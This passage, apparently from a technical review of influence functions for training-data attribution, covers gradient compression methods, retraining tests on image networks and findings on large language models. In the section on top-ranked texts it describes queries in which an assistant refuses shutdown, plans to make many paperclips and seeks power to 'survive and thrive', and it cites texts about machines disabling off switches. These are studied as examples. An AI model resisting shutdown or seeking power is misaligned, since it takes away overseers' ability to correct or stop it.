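This is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA, but weaker evidence about the texts at the top of a ranking. Grosse and colleagues found that a few texts have far higher influence scores than the rest, and they studied this heavy tail using the top 0.01% of 5 million sequences. A random sample of 500 would include one of those about one time in twenty, so a high correlation mostly shows that the method scores ordinary texts correctly. The language-model test used a model with 810 million parameters, whereas the most striking findings came from the model with 52 billion. Agreement with the PBRF also doesn't guarantee agreement with retraining.

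### Storing compressed gradients

Query batching works best when all the queries are known in advance, because each new batch requires another pass over the data. But a developer investigating a model usually thinks of new queries along the way. The alternative is to store the training gradients, but Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes in half precision. Storing one for each of Chang and colleagues' 365 million documents would take almost 6 billion gigabytes. A second family of methods therefore compresses the gradients before storing them.

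The simplest score in this family is gradient similarity, the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient. It ignores curvature and so treats every direction in parameter space alike, including those that nearly every text pushes on. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that multiplying by the damped inverse, which gradient similarity omits, nearly removes the directions whose curvature is far above λ and keeps those far below it. This gives less weight to common gradient directions, much as the word-matching formula TF-IDF gives little weight to common words. In a toy language model that only counts words, the influence function is itself a form of TF-IDF.

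TRAK, from Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a linear model whose input features are the network's gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces d numbers to a much smaller k while roughly preserving dot products. The score, apart from its sign convention, is

cᵢ φ_qᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ

where φᵢ and φ_q are the compressed gradients of the model's output on training example i and on the query, Φ stacks the compressed gradients of all training examples, and cᵢ is the slope of the loss on example i with respect to the output. The matrix to invert is now only k by k. TRAK discards the network's nonlinearity and whatever the random projection fails to preserve. Park and colleagues also dropped the leverage correction in practice, because it made little difference.

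For a large model, even the random matrix is too big to store. LoGra, a method from 2024, shrinks each layer's gradient using one small random matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs. Reducing the GPT-2 layer to 96 by 384 numbers takes about 1.3 million random numbers with LoGra, compared with 87 billion for a single dense projection with the same output size. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that attribution improved as projections grew, but larger projections take more storage, and the curvature matrix grows with the square of the projection size.

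TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, also projects gradients from both sides. It rescales them using statistics from the optimizer, corrects them with an approximate curvature matrix, and scales each one to unit length. Scaling to unit length removes each gradient's magnitude and keeps only its direction, so the scores no longer estimate the size of any change. However, Kreer and colleagues observe that TrackStar can cover a full pretraining corpus, whereas EK-FAC requires searching a sample.

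LoRIF compresses LoGra's projected gradients further by storing each as the product of two thin matrices. At the highest compression, a 96 by 384 matrix is stored as 480 numbers (96 + 384) instead of 36,864. Li and colleagues found that, for the same storage, a larger projection with this rough compression worked better than a smaller one stored more accurately. In a test with 1,000 queries and 233,000 training examples, LoGra took 211 seconds, almost all of it spent loading gradients, and LoRIF took 7. LoRIF also keeps curvature for only a limited number of dominant directions and uses a plain dot product for the rest.

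Heo and colleagues store only one bit per number. Their method first multiplies the gradients by the square root of EK-FAC's damped inverse, so that the dot product of two transformed gradients gives the influence score. It keeps the directions with the highest curvature, then finds the combinations of them that account for most of the variation among training gradients. It stores only the sign of each resulting coordinate, plus one number per weight matrix for the coordinates' typical size. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this reduces storage from 62 gigabytes per example to 116 kilobytes.

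In retraining tests on GPT-2, the one-bit method with 96 kilobytes per example got a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method with 1,536 kilobytes. On larger models, Heo and colleagues could only check how well the rankings agreed with EK-FAC's. To justify this, they show that across their GPT-2 configurations, agreement with EK-FAC near the top of the ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the LDS. Agreement with EK-FAC is therefore a reasonable way to choose between compression methods, but it would not reveal an error that EK-FAC itself makes at 32 billion parameters.

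### What the theory says about TRAK

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* calculates how much error each of TRAK's steps adds. The leave-one-out formula adds very little. Treating the network as linear adds an error as large as the influence being estimated, so the exact ranking can be wrong. TRAK still separates strong influences from weak ones because they differ so much in size.

Random projection can erase the difference in influence between related and unrelated training examples. Let B be the length of the model's true parameter vector and n the number of training examples. A training example's influence is of order B²/n on a query identical to it and at most about B/n on an unrelated query, a ratio of about B. Projecting from d dimensions to k multiplies the larger influence by k/d but the smaller one by only √(k/d), so the ratio shrinks to B√(k/d). With B = 10 and a projection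 that keeps 1% of the dimensions, the ratio is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and related examples no longer stand out.

A simulation with 200 parameters shows the same pattern. The measure was the 5th percentile of scores for identical pairs divided by the 95th percentile of scores for unrelated pairs, so a ratio above 1 means the two groups hardly overlap. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence, 1.49 after linearization, 0.89 when the projection kept a quarter of the dimensions, and 0.42 when it kept a tenth.

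Methods for language models compress far more than this. When Quirke and colleagues tested TrackStar on GPT-2, they kept 1,024 numbers per weight matrix, or 0.04% of the layer described above. The theory may be too pessimistic about such heavy compression, because it assumes that curvature doesn't vary too much between directions. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which a few directions dominate the curvature of real networks, and a projection may lose less when the gradients mostly lie in a few directions. But the theory also starts from an easy case, in which the related training example is identical to the query. When the relationship is weaker, the influence shrinks in proportion to the correlation between example and query, so a document that makes flattery slightly more likely would be much harder to separate from the background.

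### Whether better curvature gives better attribution

An estimate that leaves out the curvature matrix G is bound to do worse when checked against the PBRF, because the derivative of the PBRF contains G. This check therefore can't show whether curvature is worth computing. The more important test is whether better curvature estimates also improve predictions of retraining. They may not, because the formula is already a rough approximation for neural networks.

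Better approximations to the Hessian seem to improve influence scores in small networks. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, varying depth, width and training time, and examined each approximation separately. The improvement was consistent, and most of the error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects.

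ASTRA, the algorithm in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combines EK-FAC with the iterative solver. EK-FAC rescales each step so that low-curvature directions no longer converge much more slowly than the rest. The first step can reproduce the EK-FAC estimate, and a few hundred more correct its errors. ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several trained models. On a convolutional network, the averaged version scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The paper also found that the low-curvature directions were essential for accurate estimates. This may be a concern for the one-bit method, which drops the directions with the lowest curvature.

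The case for using the identity matrix instead comes mainly from the algebra of damping. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) expands the damped inverse as

(H + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ)(I − H/λ + (H/λ)² − …)

and argues for this expansion when H has low rank. If the later terms are small, the inverse is just the identity divided by λ, and gradient similarity gives the same ranking. However, low rank isn't sufficient, because the series converges only if every eigenvalue of H is smaller than λ. A single direction with high curvature breaks it.

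*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) reports a practical case of this in a model that handles images and text. The curvature estimate came from a limited sample of examples, and the damped inverse was close to a multiple of the identity outside the directions those examples covered. The calculation was numerically sound, and rankings based on separate samples had a rank correlation of 0.993. However, one would also expect stable rankings if the curvature contributed almost nothing. This result and the series expansion show how curvature can become irrelevant, but they do not show that leaving it out is harmless, because neither compares predictions with retraining.

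A small example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a layer has 1,000 directions, ten with curvature 100 and the rest with curvature 0.01. The average curvature is about 1, so the rule that Grosse and colleagues used would set λ to about 0.1. The damped inverse then multiplies the ten dominant directions by about 0.01 and the others by about 9. It therefore scales 990 directions equally, as the identity would, but nearly removes the other ten. The effect on influence estimates depends on how much of the query's and the training examples' gradients lies in those ten directions. If real models are similar, a rough curvature estimate that finds the dominant directions should give most of the benefit. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that a limited number of directions came close to the full curvature matrix on GPT-2.

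A more accurate estimate of the curvature also can't supply information that the final parameters don't contain. Quirke and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.257 and TrackStar 0.184, though TrackStar's compression may explain the difference. SOURCE, which uses approximate curvature at several points during training, reached 0.387, and differentiating through every training step reached 0.983. Part of the gap between EK-FAC and this last method is presumably due to EK-FAC's approximations, and part to ignoring the course of training. Running ASTRA on the same fine-tuned model would help show how much is due to each.

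## Retraining tests in small and image networks

Most early retraining tests used image classifiers, and their results gave influence functions a reputation for fragility. Koh and Liang had reported a correlation of 0.86 for one small convolutional network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested whether the method works as well in other networks, including much larger ones.

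### From Iris to ImageNet

Basu and colleagues trained a network and selected the training examples with the highest influence on a chosen test example. They deleted these one at a time, continued training from the finished parameters, and correlated the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. The correlations below are rank correlations unless stated otherwise.

The first tests used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because a network for it is small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably. Replacing the exact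 Hessian with an iterative solver made little difference, so most of the error must have come from something else.

They then tested image networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The table lists the networks roughly from smallest to deepest. "Hardest" is the test image with the highest loss, and "median" is one with a typical loss. Each correlation covers the 40 training images with the highest scores.

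| Network | MNIST, hardest | MNIST, median | MNIST, hardest, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, hardest | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, hardest, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
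| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlation for the hardest image fell from 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 in ResNet-50. The decline was milder on CIFAR-10, which Basu and colleagues attribute to the networks having less spare capacity on a harder dataset. Weight decay helped every network on MNIST, but three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Correlations also varied widely between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 even in the small convolutional network.

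Each number in the table comes from one test image and 40 deletions. With 40 points, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so the differences among the deeper networks on MNIST could easily be sampling noise. The gap between the smallest network and ResNet-50 is too large for noise to explain.

The largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs. For two test images, the correlations over the top 50 training images were below 0.15. When Basu and colleagues continued training on the full dataset for the same two extra passes, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which is the non-convergence gap described earlier. A drift identical in every run would add a constant to all the measured effects and leave the correlation unchanged. However, the retraining results also varied a lot, and Basu and colleagues questioned whether deleting one image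 in 1.2 million could give a reliable measurement.

### Whether the test was at fault

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of network width or depth. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

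Unlike in the original experiment, they computed influence only for the network's last layer and retrained only that layer after each deletion. This amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, which is a convex problem no matter how many layers come before. This leaves little reason to expect depth to matter, so the null result is weak evidence about networks in which every layer can change.

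On larger networks, they largely confirmed Basu and colleagues' findings. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found a significant correlation only for the small network on MNIST. They therefore disagree with Basu and colleagues mostly about what the low correlations mean.

One of their objections is that rank correlation can make poor estimates look good. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85, one where the estimates track the true changes in loss and another where they deviate badly. This is a good reason to look at the size of effects as well as their order. But because the problem is that poor estimates can get high correlations, it can't explain why the correlations for large networks were low.

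Their objection to the retraining is stronger. Continuing from the finished parameters is supposed to keep the model near its old minimum, but on MNIST the test loss jumped sharply during retraining, which suggests that the model had left it. Basu and colleagues had checked this shortcut and found that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations. The starting point is therefore less likely to be the problem, but both kinds of retraining could still be noisy.

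Noise in the measured effects limits how well any estimate can correlate with them. If a share r of their variance comes from real differences between training examples and the rest is independent noise, even a perfect estimate would have a Pearson correlation of only √r with the measurements. For ResNet-50 on MNIST, the Pearson correlation for the hardest image was 0.24, which noise alone could explain if r were 0.24², or about 6%. To estimate r, one could repeat every deletion with a different random seed and correlate the two sets of results.

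In the small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues found that correlations dropped for examples around the 30th percentile of influence, and concluded that only the top scores were precise. Noise could also explain the drop. Scores at that level are close together, so there is little real difference to detect and r is probably low. The estimates for those examples may be no worse than the ones at the top.

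### Single-example effects and training noise

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured the noise directly. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR-10, few enough to test every pair of training and test images. For each deletion, they trained from ten random starting points and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it. They then tested whether the average losses of the two groups differed.

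For a two-layer convolutional network, the average p-value was 0.33 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10, so typical effects could not be distinguished from noise. The initial weights caused more of the variation than the order of the training batches did. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the initial weights and varied only the batch order, the average p-value on MNIST fell to 0.025. In the same setting, the average was 0.79 for a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and almost no image pairs had a stable effect.

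However, an average p-value well above 0.5 is odd. If deletions had no effect, the p-values from a well-calibrated test would spread evenly between 0 and 1, and real effects would pull the average below 0.5. The high average is likely because the test compares every model that saw the example with every model that didn't, including models from different starting points. Comparing matched runs, which differ only in the deletion, would cancel much of the variation between starting points. The test therefore probably overstates how hard it is to detect an effect with matched runs, although a developer who retrains from a new seed would still face the full variation.

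Some pairs in the experiments with convolutional networks had stable effects, so noise can be separated from errors in the estimate. On these pairs, influence functions agreed better with retraining than they did overall, but the correlation was still weak. They agreed much better with the effect of one additional training step on the example. Noise therefore seems to explain only part of the failure. Much of the rest probably arises because influence functions estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining.

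The measurements in the ImageNet test were so noisy that the low correlations are weak evidence about the estimates' accuracy. Small networks provide better evidence that influence functions predict the effects of single deletions poorly, because researchers can retrain them often enough to measure some of those effects reliably.

Stable scores are not necessarily accurate. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the initial weights on MNIST, the average p-value was 0.003 for the cosine similarity between gradients, compared with 0.33 for actual retraining. They call the similarity score overconfident. Even if a developer gets the same ranking from several training runs, the effect of deleting an example may still vary from run to run.

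### Removing groups

Deleting a group of examples has a larger effect than deleting one, which is easier to detect above the noise, but influence functions assume that the change to the data is small. Koh and colleagues avoided the noise by using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, which has a single optimal solution for each training set. On each of five datasets, they built about 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They chose many of the groups to contain related examples, such as clusters of similar ones or those with high influence on the same test point. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predicted effects were usually too small.

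The cause is the same as in the four-number example: the estimates ignore the curvature lost with the deleted data. A Newton step, which corrects for this, came close to the actual effects on most of the datasets. If the group consists of identical copies of one example, the correction for the model's prediction on a test point has the same form as the leverage correction for a single example:

actual effect ≈ predicted effect / (1 − s)

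where s is the share of the curvature in the relevant direction that the group supplied, counting the penalty's contribution in the total.

The formula also shows when the predictions rank groups correctly. Suppose the predicted effects of deleting two groups are 3 and 2. If s is 0.3 for both, the actual effects are about 4.3 and 2.9, so both predictions are too small but the order is right. If s is 0.1 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, the actual effects are about 3.3 and 5, and the order reverses. Koh and colleagues constructed datasets where this happens, and others where the predicted effect of deleting a pair of examples had the wrong sign. A stronger penalty makes s smaller for every group, which brings the predictions closer to the actual effects.

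The share s is largest when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction. If a disposition came from one concentrated source with nothing else like it in the data, influence scores could badly underestimate the effect of removing that source. When a developer adds data instead, influence functions tend to overestimate the effect.

The method also worked reasonably well on groups that researchers had not constructed for the test. For MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, Koh and colleagues estimated the effect of removing each worker's contributions. Their estimates correlated with the results of retraining at 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the test sentences. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence.

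Koh and colleagues left open whether these results extend to neural networks. In preliminary tests on ResNet-18, Basu and colleagues found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST across group sizes. Later results on random subsets, such as ASTRA's on a convolutional network, were more encouraging, but deleting a random subset usually changes the model less than deleting a coherent group.

### Small changes to the query

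*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) uses "fragile" in a different sense, which concerns changes to the test input and involves no retraining. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou took a pretrained image network and trained only its last layer, using 1,000 pictures of roses and sunflowers. They then altered test images too slightly for a person to notice, without changing the predicted label, and compared the influence scores before and after.

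In the influence formula, only the gradient ∇f depends on the test image. Ghorbani and colleagues calculated how each pixel of the test image affected the scores of the three most influential training images, then moved every pixel by up to 8 units in the direction that lowered those scores. On average, only two of the top five training images stayed in the top five, and the scores before and after were essentially uncorrelated. After random changes of a similar size, the rank correlation was still about 0.8. In one case, the targeted changes made the network more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to roses.

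Ghorbani and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the method is broken, since the scores can be correct for both images if the network itself responds differently to them. Only the last layer was trainable, so the problem was also close to the convex case in which influence functions work best. The experiment shows that an explanation of one output may not explain similar outputs. A developer studying a disposition would do better to use many prompts and check whether the same training examples keep appearing.

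### What carries over to language models

The decline from small networks to ResNet-50 doesn't imply that influence functions must fail in language models, because the experiments don't separate a network's size from its size relative to the data. ResNet-50 has about 400 parameters per training image on MNIST and 21 on ImageNet. The 8-billion-parameter language model of Chang and colleagues had about 22 parameters per document, but it had 20 training tokens per parameter, and it was trained to predict each token. The language model therefore resembles the ImageNet network if the number of documents is what matters, but has far less spare capacity if the number of tokens is.

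Pretraining also differs from these experiments in the number of passes over the data. Nguyen and colleagues trained their convolutional networks for 15 or 30 passes, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 99% of its training images correctly but only 38% of its test images. Pretraining usually involves one pass or a few over most documents, so the model is less likely to memorize any one of them. Pretraining also stops well short of a minimum, which makes the non-convergence gap a greater concern. Fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset is more like the image experiments. The vision transformer is the closest comparison to fine-tuning, and its lack of stable effects casts doubt on claims about individual fine-tuning examples.

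An image classifier's loss on a test image depends on one label, whereas the log-probability of a language model's response is a sum over many tokens, and a developer can average it over many prompts. Averaging should reduce the effect of quirks in individual prompts, but it can't remove variation between training runs that affects all the prompts together.

Deleting one document from Chang and colleagues' corpus would remove about one part in 365 million of the training data, compared with one in 60,000 for MNIST. Repeating the single-deletion experiments at that scale would mostly measure noise. Basu and colleagues recommended deleting groups for large models. For a language model, the group has to be large enough for its effect to exceed the variation between seeds, and measuring that variation requires several runs with random deletions of the same size.

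## What the top-ranked training texts look like in large models

Retraining the largest models repeatedly is impractical, so researchers who apply influence functions to them have mostly read the top-ranked texts and judged whether they make sense. In the best-known example, Grosse and colleagues (2023) compared four pretrained Anthropic models, which had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

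### From shared phrases to shared themes

In the shutdown query, the assistant refuses to be shut down and replies that it enjoys living and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, all the top 20 texts share short strings of words with this reply but have little or nothing to do with its meaning. One is about an Israeli government that has "no right to continue existing", and another is about Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing under their own authority".

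For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts share few words with the reply, but they have a common theme of wanting to go on living. The highest-ranked one is a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer called Hal, who seems lonely, asks why the crew has to leave. The next describes a man dying of thirst in a desert. The top result of the separate word-filtered search, an argument between the body parts of a chronically ill person, has the same theme.

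Other queries followed the same pattern. The scores in the table are estimates of how much one more copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the whole reply. They are in nats (natural-log units), so a score of 1 means the reply would become about 2.7 times as likely.

| Query | Text shown for the 810-million model | Text shown for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant rejects a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness as "a race to the bottom" | Comment about parody that contains the same phrase (0.681) | Article on designing objectives for AI agents (0.126) |
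| Assistant jokes that Justin Bieber is Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback, which the reply mentions (2.570) | Satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| Word problem about selling clips | Legal text about clips on an elevator (0.411) | Explanation of a puzzle about averages (0.081) |
| Binary search code with obscured variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search in Java (0.015) |
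| Plan for making many paperclips | The word "paper" over and over (0.910) | Passage on an AI that protects itself from human intervention (0.075) |
| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | Economics text that names the index (0.122) | Economics text that names the index (0.055) |

Scale made less difference for queries about simple facts (last row). The top 100 texts often contained the information needed to complete the sentence, whatever the model's size.

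Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence carries over between languages. They took the top ten English texts for the shutdown query and for a query about the composition of water, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and computed the influence of the same English texts on the translations. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size.

### How many texts contribute to one reply

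For the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight queries. None of the texts scored above 1 nat, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The article on AI objectives, with a score of 0.126, would make the trade reply about 13% more likely. If the model gave each word of a 100-word reply a probability of 37%, the reply would contain 100 nats of information. It would take about 1,000 texts scoring 0.1 nats each to account for that reply, assuming that their effects add up. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these replies from many texts together.

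The scores are very uneven. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But in a scan of 5 million texts, 1% is 50,000, far more than anyone would read. Grosse and colleagues call the percentages crude because they leave out negative scores. If many small scores are random noise that would cancel out when positive and negative scores are added, counting only the positive ones inflates the total and makes influence look less concentrated than it is.

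The highest scores roughly follow a power law. For the shutdown query, the fitted distribution falls so slowly that its standard deviation is infinite, so a longer search would probably keep finding texts with even higher scores.

A training text can score low even when it contains the exact passage that the model repeats, so a low score doesn't show that the model learned something abstract. Grosse and colleagues ran six queries with famous quotations that the assistant could complete from memory, and the top 100 texts for each contained nearly identical passages. The top text for the opening of the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top text for the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, although it contained the whole sentence. One more copy of a sentence that the model already knows adds little, which is the two-copy problem again. Better evidence against copying is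 that searches for the assistant's ordinary replies did not find texts with matching passages, even when the searches favored shared words.

Deleting the ten top-ranked texts would probably do very little to remove a disposition from a model. A developer would have to remove a whole theme from the training data, and summed influence scores are least reliable for that kind of removal.

### Whether influence becomes more abstract with scale

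Grosse and colleagues consider the shift from shared phrases to shared themes one of their most consistent findings. The evidence for a general trend comes mostly from people reading the top texts for a modest number of queries, though the contrast in the shutdown lists is striking. The published examples are also partly selected. For the clips, binary search and paperclip queries, the texts shown for the largest model ranked second, third and fourth. The higher-ranked texts for the first two of these queries were also about mathematics and code, so the selection probably didn't create the pattern.

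Grosse and colleagues left some texts out of their published comparisons because almost all of the influence came from one or two tokens. These texts often looked irrelevant, and they marked a text as spurious if √(Σaₜ²) / Σ|aₜ| was above 2/3, where aₜ is the influence of token t. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 if three do. They don't know whether such texts reflect errors in the calculation or real influence. If the influence is real, the filter removes texts that would count against abstraction, and it could make the largest model look more abstract than it is.

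Grosse and colleagues also had crowdworkers summarize the top few texts for seven queries and explain how they related to the query. The crowdworkers found most of the texts relevant. But people looking for a connection can often find one, especially when the theme is as broad as survival. In a stricter test, readers would rate the relevance of top texts from all four models, mixed with random texts and texts from a keyword search, without knowing the source of each.

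Influence also differs from relevance. In Sindlinger and colleagues' controlled experiments, top-ranked texts were relevant on average, but some lacked the property under study. Relying on only the top-ranked text is even riskier. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) studied how OLMo models, whose training data is public, state their confidence in an answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was usually about expressing confidence, not about the content of the question. But the ten most influential texts about content had more influence on average than the ten most influential texts about confidence.

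Even if the lists are accurate, they may look more abstract for the large model because it has less left to learn from a repeated phrase, not because it learned the behavior from more abstract sources. When a model gives the next word a probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to that word's output score is 1 − p. If a small model gives "bottom" a probability of 0.5 after "a race to the" and a large model gives it 0.99, this factor is 0.5 in the small model and 0.01 in the large one. It enters the dot product of gradients twice, through the query and through the training text, so the phrase's contribution falls from 0.25 to 0.0001. The inverse curvature offsets part of the drop, but damping limits how much.

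Texts with the phrase would then rank lower in the large model's list, and thematic texts would rank higher even if their influence had not grown. The lower scores for the 52-billion-parameter model in every row of the table fit this explanation. The translation test is evidence against saturation being the full explanation, because the influence of English texts on Korean and Turkish replies grew with scale, and saturation can only lower scores. But the smallest model may have been too weak in Korean and Turkish for any English text to help.

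Differences in the calculation could also play a part. To save memory, Grosse and colleagues used a coarser version of EK-FAC for the largest model, though this lowered accuracy only slightly in the smallest one. The choice of layers matters more, and can make the same model look either abstract or superficial. When they restricted the calculation to the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts were related to the query by theme, but the upper and lower layers gave texts that shared words with it. In one query, the assistant says it wants to gain power to "survive and thrive". The top text for the upper layers was about companies that "survive and thrive", while the top text for the middle layers was an essay about machines that disable their off switches.

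*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compared models of 57 million and 760 million parameters trained on the same range of datasets, and found that changing the data usually affected their losses in similar ways. This does not necessarily contradict the trend. Both models are smaller than any that Grosse and colleagues used, so the comparison does not cover the sizes at which they saw the change. It also concerns whole datasets, and two models could benefit equally from more fiction on average while drawing on different passages for one reply.

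Retraining would test this most directly. A researcher could make three copies of the corpus: one without the texts that share phrases with a set of replies, one without the texts that share only a theme with them, and one without a random set of texts of the same size. They could then train a small and a large model on each copy. If influence becomes more abstract with scale, removing the thematic texts should matter relatively more for the large model. Until someone does this, the claim seems plausible for the replies that Grosse and colleagues studied but poorly established as a general law.

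### Word order and the reversal curse

One pattern in the top texts led to a prediction about training. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", influence is measured only on the name. Grosse and colleagues noticed that the top texts mentioned the presidency before the name, even when their wording varied a lot. They then wrote texts about invented facts, such as that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and computed each text's influence.

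Reworded texts kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence dropped, and deleting the description didn't lower it further, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. According to the estimate, a text with the name first would teach the model to produce the words "Zorald Pfaff" but not to connect them with the presidency.

Translation showed the same effect. A text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations scored 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the order reversed, it scored 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for a text that contained only Mandarin.

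Grosse and colleagues suggest that this happens because a transformer represents the words it has read in its lower layers and works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. Training on "George Washington was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent Washington, but going from "the first President" to Washington requires the upper layers to produce his name. Since the layers don't share weights, what the lower layers learn doesn't carry over to the upper ones. They caution that real training might overcome this through nonlinear processes that influence functions miss.

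In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested a closely related prediction by fine-tuning GPT-3 models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third group appeared in both orders, to help the models learn that such facts are reversible.

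The models learned the facts only in the order they had seen. With new prompts in that order, the largest model produced the right description 50% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. In the opposite order, its accuracy was 0% and 0.1%. Also in the opposite order, Berglund and colleagues found no significant difference between the log-probabilities of the correct name and a random name in any of 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes. When the prompt contained the fact, almost all the models could reverse it perfectly.

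This is good evidence for the influence estimates, because both studies measured log-probability and found practically no transfer. The test was also favorable because fine-tuning starts from a finished model, as the PBRF does, so it can't show whether full pretraining would avoid the problem. But Berglund and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch on synthetic data. The influence estimates therefore seem to reflect a real limit on what these models learn. However, predicting that a whole class of texts has no effect is easier than correctly ranking millions of documents with small effects.

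Later work has clarified where the limit comes from. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversal task where Llama, an ordinary next-word predictor, scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that more text won't remove the problem, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so most names are rare and some facts will appear in only one order even in trillions of words. Training on each text forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

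The remedies don't seem to give models a single representation of a fact that works in both directions. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied models trained to fill in masked words. These models could reverse a fact only if they had been trained to predict the entity they later had to name, and they appeared to store the two directions as separate entries. This fits the general idea behind Grosse and colleagues' explanation, that models learn separately about the entities they read and the entities they predict.

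Swapping A and B isn't always a fair test, though. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B", and a model that doesn't reverse the sentence in those cases hasn't made a mistake.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to investigate whether models solve simple mathematics problems by retrieving answers or by applying methods they have learned. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. They asked each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered correctly, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered arithmetic and slopes for the smaller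 model, and slopes and linear equations for the larger one. Each model could solve both of its problem types at least 80% of the time.

The study scored influence on the whole response, including the intermediate steps, and divided the score by the response's information content to make long and short responses comparable. If a model applies a method to slope problems, the same documents should help with different problems, whereas if it retrieves the answers, different documents should help with each one.

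The scores of the 5 million documents were positively correlated between many questions that required the same method, but mostly uncorrelated between factual questions. With so many documents, even a correlation of 0.002 would be more than four standard errors from zero, so statistical significance means little, and a few documents with extreme scores can dominate this kind of correlation. More convincingly, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation between them. They think the correlation between reasoning questions comes partly from the format of the working but mostly from the method.

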